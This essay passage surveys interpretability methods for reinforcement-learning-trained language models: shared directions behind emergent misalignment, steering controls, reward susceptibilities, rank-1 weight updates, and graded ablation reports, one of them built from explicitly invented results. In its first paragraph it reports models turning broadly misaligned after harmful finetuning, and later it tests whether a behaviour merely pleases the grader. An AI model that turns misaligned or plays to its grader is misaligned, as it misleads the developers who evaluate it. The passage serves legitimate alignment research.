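The clearest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from research on emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar internal directions in models trained separately on different harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that were shared across four unrelated subjects and present before any harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. But removing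 the same directions from the weight updates instead left misalignment at 26.6%. So if an intervention in one place fails, that doesn't prove two behaviours are independent.

Steering experiments need their own controls because steering too strongly damages the model's behaviour in general. At five times the basic strength, Yap's agent stopped using tools altogether. Researchers should also steer with a random vector of the same size and check that the answers still make sense. They should repeat each test on the starting model, because if accuracy and brevity were already separable there, the reward terms did not create that separation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training changed the model's internal features only slightly, mostly in late layers and in features related to formatting, and steering those features recovered about 80% of the gain.

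Training a small special-purpose model for each behaviour and looking for its vector there could be misleading. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training left such strong traces of its subject that they appeared even when the model read random web text. A vector from a model trained only on medical uncertainty might therefore mostly encode medicine. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces, but sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn.

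### Small changes to a reward

Researchers can use measures called susceptibilities to study how a trained network responds to a very small change, instead of deleting a reward and retraining. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) adapted these measures from supervised learning to reinforcement learning in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*.

The calculation starts with regret G(w), the best achievable return minus the return of a network with parameters w. Around the trained network, it gives every nearby setting of the parameters a probability that is higher when regret is lower:

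p(w) ∝ e^(−nβG(w)) φ(w).

Here nβ controls how strongly low regret counts, and φ keeps the settings close to the trained one. Now choose a component C, such as one layer, and let O_C be the regret that comes from varying only that layer. If a small change of size h alters the regret, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of O_C responds, divided by nβ:

χ_C = (1/nβ) ∂E[O_C]/∂h = −Cov(O_C, ∂G/∂h).

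For a reward that is a weighted sum, let h be a small increase in the weight on term i. This raises the return by h times that term's average score R_i(w), so apart from a constant, ∂G/∂h is −R_i(w). The formula becomes

χ_C,i = Cov(O_C, R_i).

Researchers can therefore estimate the response without retraining, by sampling nearby parameters. This produces a list of numbers for each reward term, one per component. If the accuracy and brevity terms had large values in different layers, that would be some evidence that the network handles them in different places. If their lists were proportional, the two terms would depend on the same components in the same way.

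Elliott and colleagues define susceptibilities for changes in the reward, the starting position and the rules of the environment, but their experiments changed only the starting position. They studied a small network, divided into six components, that guides a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The susceptibilities kept changing late in training, when the mouse's behaviour was almost fixed, so they showed internal changes that behavioural scores would not show. Separate steering experiments supported the results, since the network was on average harder to steer away from the directions that stood out.

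The method is far from settling questions about language models. Elliott and colleagues only discuss extending it to them, and sampling nearby settings of billions of parameters would be much harder. The result also depends on how researchers divide the network, because two mechanisms in the same layer would look like one. A susceptibility describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can't predict the effect of removing a reward term completely.

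### One direction in the weights

Reinforcement learning may change a network's weights in a surprisingly simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and split each matrix of differences into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest first. Each piece has rank 1, meaning that it reads the input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. They kept only the largest piece of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. On average the result had about 99% of the reasoning performance of the fully trained model. Supervised training didn't show the same pattern.

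Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but they define their measure as the ratio of the two models' accuracies. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 79.2% would have 99% of the trained model's accuracy and still have 96% of the gain. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also reports that keeping more pieces barely changes performance.

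It would be tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model one thing, and so favours a single shared disposition. Low rank doesn't show this, for several reasons. The update has rank 1 within each matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices, so accuracy could depend on some of them and brevity on others. Even a single matrix can serve several behaviours. Its effect on an input x is

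σ₁u₁(v₁·x),

so the size and sign of the change depend on the input, and later layers can turn the same signal into different behaviour in different contexts. A higher rank wouldn't prove that there were several dispositions either. Cai and colleagues found that some of the smaller pieces also improved reasoning when they used them alone, so several directions can serve one ability.

Their tests covered only reasoning benchmarks, which can't show whether the discarded pieces carried other behaviours. Researchers could check this in the three-reward study with little extra work by adding the rank-1 part of the full run's update to the starting model and measuring accuracy, brevity and uncertainty. If accuracy returned but brevity didn't, at least part of what the model learned about brevity would lie elsewhere in the weights. If all three returned, the dispositions could still be either separate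 or shared.

### Grading evidence that is incomplete

A team that plans all these tests will probably finish only some of them, and its report should make the gaps visible. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, does this for a search agent. Its reward combined correctness with terms for grounding answers in retrieved text, for keeping searches few and for avoiding repeated ones. A gate reduced the other terms to almost nothing when the answer was wrong. The book grades each ablation, and these are five of them:

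| Change | State of the run | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | Collapsed, stopped at about step 600 | Strong |
| No gate | Finished | Strong |
| No grounding term | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Moderate |
| No cost term | Paused at about step 250 | Weak or pending |
| No term for repeated searches | Not started | Pending |

These grades let a reader see at once that the gate has better evidence than the cost term. But they mostly reflect whether a run finished, and a finished run can still have only one seed or an unreliable metric. In Verma's example of an unreliable metric, two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma treats the agent's ranking above the other versions as supported and its average score as unresolved.

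For a claim about structure, the grade should also take account of seeds, placebos and rival accounts. A report on the uncertainty reward in the three-reward study might look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The reward makes the model hand over more questions it would get wrong | Six seeds, and deletion and the yoked placebo agree | Strong |
| It leaves brevity unchanged | Six seeds, interval within the 2-point margin | Strong |
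| It leaves accuracy unchanged | Six seeds, interval from −4 to +3 points | Undecided |
| The behaviour is not grader-pleasing | No effect of beliefs in two of six seeds tested, other seeds not run | Moderate |
| The model controls it separately from brevity | Steering on one seed, no random vector | Weak |
| The separation holds in agent tasks | Not started | No result |

With these results, the developers could say that the reward works and doesn't make answers longer. They would have to present the internal separation as a hypothesis until they had repeated the steering experiment on more seeds and included the missing control.
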